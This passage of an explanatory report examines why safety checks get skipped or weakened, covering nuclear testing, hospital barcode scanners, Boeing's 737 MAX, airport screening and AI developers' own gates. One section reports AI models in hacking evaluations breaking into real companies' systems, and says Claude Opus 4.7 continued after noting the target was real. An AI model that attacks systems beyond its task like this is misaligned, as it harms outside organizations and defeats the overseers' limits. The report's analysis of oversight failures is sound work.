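Their clearest example is the main steam isolation valves, which can shut off the steam leaving the reactor. Using 1985 reports from 30 boiling-water reactors, they estimated that each quarterly test had a 6.7 per cent chance of causing an upset that required a shutdown. These shutdowns added about 1.8 core-damage accidents per 10 million years of reactor operation. The faults that the tests detected accounted for 5.2 accidents over the same period, so quarterly testing was worthwhile.

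More frequent tests cause more shutdowns, and each one finds fewer faults. As with the pump, the total risk is lowest when the two risks are equal, which here happens at an interval of 54 days. At least one plant was testing every two weeks. Scaling the published figures to that interval gives a total risk of about 12.5 accidents per 10 million years, compared with 7 for quarterly testing and 6 at 54 days. Testing that often therefore probably did more harm than good, if the plant resembled the one in the researchers' risk model.

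By the same calculation, quarterly tests seem much better than tests every two weeks. The calculation is less useful for judging very long intervals because it is based on a constant chance of a mistake, and staff who rarely perform a test may get worse at it. Kim and colleagues advised against extending an interval to more than about twice its length.

Wear complicates matters further. In the researchers' model of a diesel generator, monthly testing stops being worthwhile after 61 tests, about five years after the last overhaul. Quarterly testing remains worthwhile for 111 tests, or about 28 years. But by then the total risk under quarterly testing is about three times what it is when monthly testing reaches its own limit, because the generator has had much longer to develop faults that nobody has found. A gentler schedule isn't necessarily a safer one. (The figures are rough, because the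 researchers combined data from many different generators.)

American regulators later moved towards this kind of calculation. NEI (2007), a guide from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, describes how plant operators can set the frequency of most tests themselves. NRC staff approved the method that September and made it available to every American power reactor, provided that operators documented the quality of their risk calculations. AI developers can likewise compare the risk a test finds with the risk it adds, but they don't yet have the decades of failure records that make nuclear operators' estimates believable.

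### What happened when AI models reached real companies?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later paused some training, as described above.

Two days after the disclosure, Anthropic began checking its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, each involving a different model and victim. The earliest incident was in April.

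| Model | Runs | Who was affected | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A company lost credentials, and the model reached a database with several hundred rows of its data | Stated in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Malicious software ran on 15 systems, including a security company's, and the model used that company's credentials to go further | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
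| An internal research model | 1 | The model broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

All six runs were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into an invented company's computers and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the model that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access. In fact, the machines were connected to the internet, which Anthropic blames on a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Neither company noticed the connection until July.

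Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Many of the other runs may never have had a working connection, so the rate among runs that did could be much higher. Even at one in 23,500, a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests would see about four accidents per 100,000 runs.

Anthropic tried to notify the three affected organizations on 27 July. The two it reached had not detected anything either, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July. These tests ran without Anthropic's filters and monitoring for released models, because the aim was to measure what the models could do without them.

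On 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations, including those that outside partners helped to run. It promised to monitor test records more closely and check its suppliers more strictly, and it was arranging for METR to review the incidents with access to all the transcripts.

Anthropic uses these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. While they are suspended, it must either delay releasing a new model or release it knowing less about it. An accident in one test can therefore weaken the checks on unrelated models.

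### Did the tests create the harm or reveal it?

Anthropic mostly blames the way it set up the tests. It calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software and instructions around the model. There is good evidence for this view, because the models had orders to break into something, wrong information about where they were, and no limits on where to look, and they worked only on their assigned task. Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the test models' actions. If so, an ordinary customer would probably never have caused these incidents, and without the tests, three organizations would not have been broken into.

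Anthropic has an interest in this reading, since a wrong setting is easier to fix than a model that behaves badly. But the reading is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own account of Opus 4.7. In all four runs, the model eventually stated that the system was real, and it never stopped for that reason. A false belief that the target was simulated can't explain what the model did after that. Anthropic answers that the model thought the real company was part of the exercise, but it also reports that the model gave this explanation in only two of the four runs.

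Mythos 5's behaviour also suggests a problem that could occur outside a test. Its early reasoning included the point that publishing the software would be unacceptable if the internet was real. It then concluded from weak evidence that the internet was not real, and never revisited that conclusion. Anthropic says that how far the model went was less than ideal, whatever it believed. Customers also make mistakes like Anthropic's. For example, an employee might tell an AI agent that it is working on a practice copy of a database when it is connected to the live one.

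The OpenAI incident is stronger evidence than the Anthropic one that the tests revealed something, because OpenAI's models had to break through their isolation first, while Anthropic's used a connection that someone had left open. A misunderstanding about internet access wouldn't explain breaking through the isolation, although OpenAI's models were also being tested on hacking.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the incidents happened in tests before deployment. Mythos 5 was already in use in June, but Anthropic didn't find the problem until late July. So Anthropic had evidence of the incidents in its files before it released the model, but nobody had read it. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search, and it found all three incidents in two days.

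As in the pump example, the failure was hidden. The barrier around the test environment had failed by April and stayed that way for about three months because nobody checked it. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before a test, and watching the records as it ran, would have helped expose the problem sooner. It also thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet at all if the instructions had made clear which systems were off limits.

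I think both readings are partly right. A badly designed test caused the harm to the three organizations, but the readiness to continue against a real target came from the model, at least in Opus 4.7. Anthropic could have discovered this readiness without causing that harm, for example by putting a realistic decoy inside a sealed network, marking it as somebody else's property, and seeing whether the model left it alone.

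The evidence doesn't show how often the same thing would happen in ordinary use. To find out, a developer could repeat the tasks in a sealed copy of the environment, with accurate instructions and the normal safeguards, and count how often the model attacks something outside its task. Only the newest of the three models stopped, and Anthropic suggests that newer models may behave better. However, that model stopped in a single run, on a different task, and Anthropic says that it needs more tests to be confident. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly says in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern in the industry.

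Isolating every test completely would protect outsiders but could make it easier for models to detect that they are being tested. Anthropic wants developers to discuss how much realism is worth the risk. If a test needs a live connection, someone could at least monitor it as it runs, stop any intrusion within minutes and tell the victim the same day.

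## Why do people work around safety checks?

The break-ins at those three organizations happened because somebody ran a test. Checks can also lead to harm when people skip them, or complete them only as a formality and leave a record that makes it look as if the check worked.

### How much effort will people put into a check?

The simplest explanation for workarounds is that people weigh the effort of following a rule against the benefit they expect from it. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) applied this idea to workplace computer security in *The Compliance Budget*, asking 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security rules. The main factors were the drawbacks and benefits to the employee personally. Someone who has to lock a laptop away every evening, for example, has all of the inconvenience, while the company gets most of the benefit.

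According to Beautement and colleagues, employees have a "budget", a limit on what they will put up with, and they comply less once they pass it. An employer can change this limit somewhat, but should save its employees' patience for the rules that matter most.

Suppose an employee will tolerate 30 minutes of security chores a week, and the company has three chores that take ten minutes each. If the company adds a fourth, the employee will drop one. The employee will probably drop whichever chore is easiest to skip unnoticed, and that could be the most important of the four. An extra check could therefore make the company less secure even if the check works perfectly.

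Seventeen interviews can't show how large the budget is, or that people have a single budget. People may judge each rule separately, in which case a new check would not make them less careful about the old ones. An employer could test this by giving the new check to a randomly chosen half of its staff and seeing whether that half became less careful about the existing checks.

*Comply or die is dead* reports a larger set of interviews, in which 126 employees gave their reasons for breaking security rules. The employees saw a conflict between security and productive work. This supports the idea that effort matters, but it again relies on self-reports, and an employee might rather say that a rule got in the way of work than admit forgetting it.

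### What did nurses do with barcode scanners?

Hospitals provide better evidence, because researchers have watched staff at work. Many hospitals put barcodes on medicines and patients' wristbands. Before giving a medicine, the nurse scans both, and a computer compares them with the doctor's order. If the patient, drug, dose or time looks wrong, the computer alerts the nurse, who can correct the mistake or override the alert and record a reason.

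*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) reports a study of five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. One was a Midwestern teaching hospital with 470 beds, and the other four belonged to an East Coast group with 929 beds. The researchers watched nurses give medicines, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, and analysed a month of computer records from the East Coast hospitals. They also drew on an exercise at the Midwestern hospital in which staff listed 202 ways that giving a medicine could go wrong, 92 of which involved the barcode system.

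The researchers found 15 kinds of workaround. In seven of them, staff skipped a step, such as scanning the patient. In another, they did steps in the wrong order, for example recording a medicine as given before the patient had swallowed it. The other seven involved steps that the procedure didn't allow. Some nurses kept spare copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes, supply cupboards or rings on their belts, and scanned those instead of the wristbands. The computer then recorded that the nurse had confirmed the patient's identity when nobody had.

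Koppel and colleagues also listed 31 probable causes of the workarounds. One was that the computer's cart was too big for some patients' rooms. Nurses would leave it in the corridor and take the scanner to the bed, where they couldn't see an alert that the medicine was for someone else. Another was that the pharmacy's tablets didn't always match the order in the computer. If the order was for 40 mg and the pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets, the nurse had the right dose, but the scanner would accept only the barcode of a single 40 mg tablet. Sometimes a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered it.

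Some workarounds came from too much trust in the scanners. Nurses were supposed to read the medicine's label before scanning it, but some stopped because they expected the computer to catch any mistake. In this case, scanning weakened an older check even though nobody found scanning a burden.

Nurses also work around checks other than barcodes. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review, mentions a study in which nurses avoided having to report errors by redefining what counted as an error.

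### Is the effort to blame, or the equipment?

In December 2005, nurses at the four East Coast hospitals overrode the computer for 10.3 per cent of the medicines they gave and for 4.2 per cent of patient identifications. The table below gives the main reasons they recorded. It leaves out some smaller categories, and some overrides may count under more than one reason.

| Recorded reason | Medicine overrides | Patient overrides |
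|---|---|---|
| Would not scan, no further detail | 24,620 | 318 |
| No readable barcode | 5,062 | 3,631 |
| Flat battery, broken scanner or other equipment failure | 575 | 1,334 |
| Procedure didn't fit the situation, such as a patient in isolation | 259 | 703 |
| Scanning slower or harder than other methods | 35 | 12 |
| No need to scan | 3 | 1 |
| All overrides with a usable reason | 31,772 | 6,035 |

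At face value, nurses' reasons for overrides count against the compliance budget explanation. Nurses attributed roughly nine in ten of nearly 38,000 overrides to scanning failures, unreadable barcodes and broken equipment, and only 47, or about one in 800, to slow or difficult scanning.

There are two reasons to doubt this. The nurses chose the recorded reason themselves, and "would not scan" is safer to tell an employer than "too slow". Also, a nurse who scans a copy of the barcode kept on the doorframe doesn't need an override, so the records omit the workarounds most obviously meant to save effort. Koppel and colleagues warn that overrides don't measure how common each workaround is. They concluded from their other evidence that most workarounds were attempts to save time, and linked slow or difficult procedures to 14 of the 15 kinds of workaround.

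Effort and equipment are also hard to separate, because bad equipment increases the effort. A five-second scan takes 30 seconds if the nurse has to try six times. If people would stop avoiding the check once everything worked properly, the hospital can solve the problem with better wristbands and batteries, and keep the check. If they would still avoid it, the check takes more effort than they think it is worth, and the hospital has to shorten it, explain it better or drop it.

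Outside pressure is a separate cause of workarounds. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) uses observations that trained students made of 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The nurses knew they were being observed, but not exactly what the observer was recording. They used at least one workaround in 3,633 (62.7 per cent) of the 5,793 times they gave a medicine. The most common type, at 36 per cent of these, was a departure from the basic procedure, such as not scanning at all.

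Workarounds were much more common when nurses were busy. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on shifts with six or more patients per nurse as on shifts with five or fewer (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 10.8). If half of the medicines on a quieter shift involved a workaround, about 85 per cent would on a busy one. The estimate is imprecise, and busy wards may differ from quiet ones in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. But if staffing is the cause, a hospital could reduce workarounds by hiring nurses, without changing the check.

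The Dutch figure of 62.7 per cent is about six times the 10.3 per cent of medicines that American nurses overrode, but the two measure different things. An observer can see workarounds that the computer can't detect, such as a nurse scanning a doorframe. The Dutch study also counted some cases where the nurse had little choice, such as when a patient's wristband had no barcode. Its figure therefore measures how often practice differed from the written procedure, whether the difference was serious or trivial.

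### Does a check still help if people work around it?

In an earlier analysis of the same Dutch data, van der Veen and colleagues found that workarounds were associated with mistakes in giving medicines. The workarounds may not have caused the mistakes, because a nurse with eight patients on an evening round is more likely both to skip a scan and to pick up the wrong packet. Koppel and colleagues listed the kinds of mistakes that each workaround could allow, but didn't measure whether they happened.

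Some workarounds are good for the patient. In an emergency, a nurse may be right to give a medicine first and scan it later. Koppel and colleagues accept that workarounds can be beneficial, neutral or dangerous, and they doubt that repeating the rules or adding new ones would make workarounds less common.

The best evidence on whether the scanners help overall comes from *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon, Keohane and colleagues, 2010), which compared hospital units with and without the barcode system while an American teaching hospital was introducing it. According to Digital Health, a news site, observers watched nurses give more than 14,000 doses. Excluding medicines given at the wrong time, they saw 776 errors on units without the system, a rate of 11.5 per cent, and 495 on units with it, a rate of 6.8 per cent. The error rate was therefore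 41 per cent lower with the system. The system also eliminated errors in copying out doctors' orders.

The hospital didn't choose at random which units got the scanners first. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, points out that the study compared early adopters with late ones and counted potential harm to patients, not actual harm. The hospital already had electronic ordering and barcode checks in its pharmacy, so the results may not apply to hospitals without them.

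Even so, the 6.8 per cent includes any errors nurses made while working around the scanners, so the 41 per cent is a large benefit that remained despite any workarounds.

The reduction in errors is also larger than would be possible if the American nurses had used workarounds as often as the Dutch nurses did and every workaround removed all protection. Scanning could then have helped with only the 37 per cent of doses that had no workaround, so if errors were spread evenly across doses, even a perfect scanner would have prevented only 37 per cent of them. Either the American nurses followed the procedure more often, or many workarounds leave some protection in place. The second is quite plausible, because a nurse who scans the medicine but not the patient, for example, can still catch a wrong dose.

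The East Coast hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied also benefited. In the year from June 2006, nurses there apparently changed what they were doing in response to 23,828 alerts. That is about 2,000 a month, compared with nearly 38,000 overrides in December 2005, or roughly 19 overrides for every correction. This may explain why people work around a check that prevents many mistakes, since a nurse deals with failed scans many times a day but rarely sees the benefit.

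### What did Boeing stand to lose from more pilot training?

A company may save many millions of dollars by influencing a check, a much larger incentive than the few seconds a nurse saves by skipping a scan. Boeing's 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that many pilots could already fly, and a group within the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had to decide how much extra training those pilots needed. A short computer course would be enough if the two versions differed only slightly. Larger differences would require each pilot to spend time in a flight simulator, which is expensive for airlines and would make the aircraft harder to sell.

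Boeing had a financial incentive to avoid an FAA requirement for simulator training on the 737 MAX. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that the company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required the training.

The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could automatically push the plane's nose down. During development, Boeing changed MCAS to act in more situations. According to the law firm Constantine Cannon's (2021) summary of the later settlement, Boeing admitted concealing information about these changes from the FAA group. The group didn't require simulator training, and pilots' manuals and training materials at US airlines didn't mention MCAS. MCAS then played a role in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

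The US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the FAA group and agreed to postpone the prosecution (*Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy*, 2021). Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion. According to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021), $1.77 billion of this was compensation for airlines and $500 million was for the families of people who died. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, about a tenth of the total.

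The case never led to a conviction. In 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, a senior Boeing pilot accused of deceiving the FAA. In 2024 the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The department and Boeing then reached a new settlement, and in November 2025 the judge dismissed the case at the department's request. The main evidence of concealment is therefore an admission Boeing made as part of a deal to avoid prosecution.

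Boeing's incentive was different from a nurse's. The possible result of the FAA's evaluation threatened Boeing, and the FAA depended on Boeing for much of the information that would determine that result. The evaluation was not especially slow or badly equipped, and making it quicker would not have helped. AI evaluators often depend on developers in the same way, as METR did for most of its assessment of Mythos 5.1. A regulator can reduce this problem by doing more of the product testing itself, or by punishing concealment heavily enough that it isn't worth the risk.

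Simulator training might not have saved the two flights. The software was dangerous in itself, and training would have helped pilots only if it had covered the way the software failed. But by concealing the changes, Boeing removed one chance for someone outside the company to ask about them.

### Did airport screening put people on the roads?

The public can avoid a check without breaking any rule. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required American airports to screen all checked bags for explosives by the end of 2002, up from about 5 per cent before the attacks. At most airports, passengers had to take their bags to a separate screening area after checking in. Some people might have decided to drive instead, which is more dangerous than flying.

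In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) estimated how many people stopped flying. They compared airports that started screening at different times. For example, JFK in New York began in October 2002, and Atlanta began around the end of the year. If passenger numbers fell more at JFK than at Atlanta in the last three months of 2002, screening may be the reason.

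Something else at JFK could have caused the fall in passenger numbers, so the researchers also looked at passengers who were only changing planes there. These passengers used the same airport and flights but didn't go through its security. Their numbers didn't clearly change, which makes it more likely that screening caused the fall among the others.

Bag screening reduced the number of passengers starting a journey by about 6 per cent overall and 9 per cent at the 50 busiest airports. On trips of under 500 miles from those airports, which are the easiest to drive instead, the number fell by about 16 per cent. A second change, federal employees taking over passenger screening, had no clear effect.

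A fall of 6 per cent is plausible even if screening added only half an hour. Blalock and colleagues valued passengers' time at about $25 an hour and put the full cost of a typical one-way trip, including the time, at $330. Half an hour would then add $12.50, or 3.8 per cent. Earlier research suggested that a 1 per cent increase in cost reduces air travel by at least 1.6 per cent, so a 3.8 per cent increase would reduce it by about 6 per cent. (The half hour is an assumption, because the researchers could find no measurements.)

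They then made a rough estimate of the deaths on the roads. They calculated that passengers gave up 3.2 million trips in the last quarter of 2002, and that each trip would have involved boarding 2.7 planes on average. In separate work, they had estimated that the roads have 15 more deaths for every million fewer times that people board a plane. Multiplying these gives:

3.2 million × 2.7 × 15 per million ≈ 129 deaths

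The first number, the fall in passengers, is very uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 11.2 per cent, which would mean between roughly 30 and 230 deaths even if the other two numbers were exact. The calculation also seems to apply the 6 per cent fall to the whole country for the entire quarter, although by the study's dates 33 of the 50 busiest airports didn't start screening until the quarter was over. The 129 is therefore better read as an estimate of the deaths that three months of screening at every airport would cause than as a count of people who died in late 2002.

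The figure of 15 deaths per million is harder to check, because it comes from the period after the attacks, when people were also afraid to fly. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, attributed 327 road deaths a month in late 2001, and as many as 2,300 in all, to travellers' response to the attacks. In another version of the paper, they gave 344 a month and about 2,170 in all. The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) reported an earlier estimate of 1,200. None of these totals measures the effect of screening alone, and most airports weren't screening all bags in late 2001.

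Other researchers doubted that large numbers of people had switched to driving. *Driving under the influence (of stress)* (2009) found no significant national increase in miles driven or in road deaths in the last three months of 2001. Deaths did rise in the Northeast, as did fatal accidents involving alcohol or drugs, which suggests that people near the attacks were driving badly because of stress. If so, some of the deaths behind the figure of 15 per million were unrelated to cancelled flights, and 129 is too high. But the test of miles driven used only nine monthly figures, so it could easily have missed a real increase.

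If screening led to roughly 129 deaths, it would have had to prevent the bombing of one medium-sized airliner in those three months to save as many lives. Nobody knows how many bombings it prevented. The data end too soon to show how long people avoided flying, although Blalock and colleagues expected passengers to return as airports made screening more convenient.

Much of the inconvenience came from how airports screened bags. The large scanning machines flagged almost 30 per cent of bags by mistake, and staff then had to search those bags by hand. By the end of 2003, seven airports had put the machines behind the check-in desks, so passengers handed over their bags as before and staff screened the bags out of sight. Blalock and colleagues assumed that this arrangement added no time for passengers. If they were right, an airport could check every bag for bombs without driving passengers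 away.

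## Have AI developers weakened or skipped their own gates?

Nurses and airline passengers work around checks that somebody else designed. AI developers wrote most of their own gates, so they can also change the rules. A company breaks its word if it skips a promised test, but not if it deletes the promise first, although the public gets the same untested model either way.

Reporters and former employees have described AI developers both weakening and skipping their own gates. The developers may have done so because the gates were burdensome, because of competition, or because they honestly judged that the old rule was wrong. The first two causes are hard to separate, because a week of testing is mainly a burden to a company in a hurry, and AI companies are in a hurry mostly because they are competing with each other.

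### Did Microsoft test GPT-4 in India without approval?

Microsoft builds products on OpenAI's models, and the two companies created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft says the companies established the review process in 2021 and used it on GPT-4.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said in a *New York Times* report that June, reprinted by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had bypassed the board at least once. He said Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and he was told it did so without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

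Microsoft denied this at the time. Its spokesman Frank Shaw said the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. Kokotajlo's evidence was also second-hand. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint in the article, although confidentiality agreements may have kept him and his colleagues from saying more.

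An innocent mix-up is possible. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had started testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, with earlier models.

However, a later account by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey supports Kokotajlo. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from Hagey's book, Microsoft did test GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to tell his board. The test probably happened, but the two accounts may not be fully independent, because Hagey relied on insiders, who may include the people Kokotajlo heard the story from.

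Neither account gives a motive. Microsoft may have thought of a trial as part of testing, not as a release. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, expressing that attitude in early 2023: "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab." He was talking about Microsoft's products in general and didn't mention the Indian trial. Microsoft could equally have known it needed approval and not wanted to wait.

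Another claim about skipped approvals is weaker. According to Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. If this account is right, the directors had false information about a gate, but it doesn't follow that OpenAI released the other two enhancements.

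The second claim comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contends that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked an expert on non-profit boards to assume this was true and say what a board should do. The expert answered that no board could accept such conduct, but that answer is not evidence that the conduct took place.

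### Did OpenAI fit GPT-4o's tests to the launch date?

A company can also keep a gate and leave it too little time to work. GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, gave OpenAI its first big chance to use its Preparedness Framework. A *Washington Post* report, reprinted by the Sun Journal, says that testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week to meet a date that the company's leaders had set. Fortune (2024) gives the figure as nine days. (Outside testers had been trying successive versions of the model for much longer, but the framework's tests for catastrophic risks came at the end.)

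The *Post* relied mainly on three anonymous sources, one of whom said OpenAI had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, agreed that the timing was "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to finish the tests. He described a better organised process than the party suggests. In April, he and the company's leaders agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests revealed anything alarming. The team rehearsed for weeks, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

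Under this plan, a bad result could change which version OpenAI launched but not the launch date. This is a real and quite clever gate, as long as the older version is safe and a week is enough to notice a problem. It is doubtful that a week was enough, because both the testers and the reviewers were hurried.

OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the company "didn’t cut corners", though the launch had been stressful. The preparedness team's verdict was "Let’s not do it again." The spokeswoman said that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future.

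The problem was the launch date rather than the price of the tests, which OpenAI was evidently willing to pay. Competition probably influenced that date. Another Fortune (2024) report describes relentless pressure to release GPT-4o and its successor o1, which strained the research and safety teams. Many employees thought o1 wasn't ready, but Altman pushed to launch it anyway to strengthen OpenAI's reputation as a leader in AI. The employees may have meant that o1 was unreliable or unimpressive as well as unsafe, so this is better evidence that OpenAI rushed than that it ignored a danger.

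### Which safety reports came late or not at all?

A developer can finish its tests on time and still publish the results late, or never. In spring 2025, Google DeepMind took weeks to publish a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its flagship model. The first version, published in April, had little detail, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

Customers were already using the model, so outsiders who found a gap in the tests could no longer object before the release. The late report doesn't show that Google tested late, because its staff may have finished every test before the launch and then been slow to write up the results. Obsolete gives no reason for the delay, and the dates are as consistent with a staff shortage as with a race against OpenAI.

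A report published on time may still contain very little. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) examined whether six developers reported test results both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards estimate what an attacker could do after removing or bypassing them, while tests with safeguards estimate what someone could do with the product as sold. Readers need both, because a model that refuses every dangerous request could be either harmless or very dangerous in the hands of someone who steals it.

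OpenAI's report on o1 gave fairly detailed results for both the finished product and versions that seldom refuse requests. Anthropic reported only on versions of Claude that seldom refuse, without defining how seldom, and Google reported only on the finished version of Gemini 1.5. Meta summed up its work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons for Llama 3.1 in one sentence, reporting that it had not detected a meaningful improvement in what malicious people could do. The Chinese company Alibaba published a cursory evaluation, and its competitor DeepSeek published none for DeepSeek-V3.

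Because of these gaps, outsiders often can't tell a thorough test from a token one, though not every gap breaks a promise the company made. Bowen and colleagues accept that some results are too sensitive to publish and suggest that developers share these with government institutes.

OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson explained this by citing the new version of the company's Preparedness Framework, which covers releases with "a plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous capability that existing safeguards don't address. The spokesperson also cited a 2023 statement that, in CyberScoop's account, reserves safety testing resources for models more powerful than the current industry frontier. GPT-4.1 was a modified version of an existing model, so by these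 standards it was too minor to need a report.

However, OpenAI had published reports for earlier models of this kind. SplxAI, which sells security testing, also found a difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o that customers might have wanted to know about. It built a financial advice chatbot with each model and ran more than 1,000 simulated tests. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to stray off topic and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI got better results after spending four to five hours rewriting the instructions from scratch, which many customers wouldn't have known to do.

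This result doesn't contradict OpenAI, because the framework covers severe harms, and a bank's chatbot giving the wrong kind of advice isn't one. Even if OpenAI is right that GPT-4.1 posed no new risk of catastrophe, its customers could still have needed a report.

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, made the narrower criticism that the company should be clearer that it had backed away from an earlier commitment. He accepted that people can disagree about whether modified models need testing, and thought it better to withdraw a commitment than to break it. GPT-4.1 is the only one of these cases in which the company mentioned saving effort in its explanation. If saving effort was the reason, OpenAI could have compromised by publishing a short report on what had changed since GPT-4o, which would have taken little work.

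The new framework also dropped persuasion, which includes using AI to spread disinformation or influence elections, from the risks that OpenAI tests for before release. The company said it wanted to concentrate on the "specific risks that matter most", and would deal with persuasion through stricter licence terms and research to detect influence campaigns. Moving the check to after release is reasonable if most influence campaigns only become visible once people are running them, but it means that OpenAI will discover an unusually persuasive model after the public has it.

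### Did Anthropic keep its promise to define the next safety level?

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels 2 and 3 and promised to define level 4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". Keeping that promise would have prevented the company from choosing the pass mark after seeing a powerful model's test scores.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with level 3 safeguards. Obsolete pointed out that Anthropic's policy, updated eight days earlier, did not define level 4 as the company had promised. The policy broadly described the capabilities that would call for level 4, but left out the "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to them. Anthropic still announced that it had ruled out the need for level 4 protection for Opus 4, a claim outsiders could not check without published tests.

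Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and that an October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of safeguards and dropped the requirement to define future standards in advance. It later added that the policy did define capability thresholds for level 4. It also denied that it could change its commitments whenever it liked, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose any change and the board must approve it, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

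Anthropic changed the rule seven months before it released Opus 4, so it doesn't seem to have dropped the promise at the last minute to save a launch. But it could have been more open about the change. The list of versions on its website didn't mention that the promise had gone, and readers had to open a linked document comparing the old and new text to find out.

The approval process is also a weaker protection than it sounds. According to Obsolete, the trust should have appointed three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors.

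Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise is unclear. It may have concluded that nobody can write good tests for abilities that no model has yet, which would be a sensible reason to change the rule. It may also have found the work too slow to finish before its next big model. Anthropic's answers support the first explanation but don't exclude the second.

### May a developer lower its standards because a rival has?

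In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to reduce the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability in the same area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

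OpenAI reasons that a rival's release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If a criminal could get the same help from an unprotected model elsewhere, a strict filter on ChatGPT would stop few attacks but still block many harmless questions from biologists.

This depends on how easily criminals can switch. If the rival's model is expensive or harder to use, or its owner later withdraws it, OpenAI's filter still does some good. The promise to stay ahead of the rival also guarantees little if the rival's safeguards are weak. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 out of 10 and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards score 4. OpenAI could lower its own to 5. If a third company then releases an equally capable model with safeguards that score 1, OpenAI could go down to 2. The condition about overall risk might stop it sooner,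 but OpenAI decides whether that condition is met.

In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the pledge to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether Anthropic pauses now depends partly on what other companies are doing, rather than only on its own safeguards.

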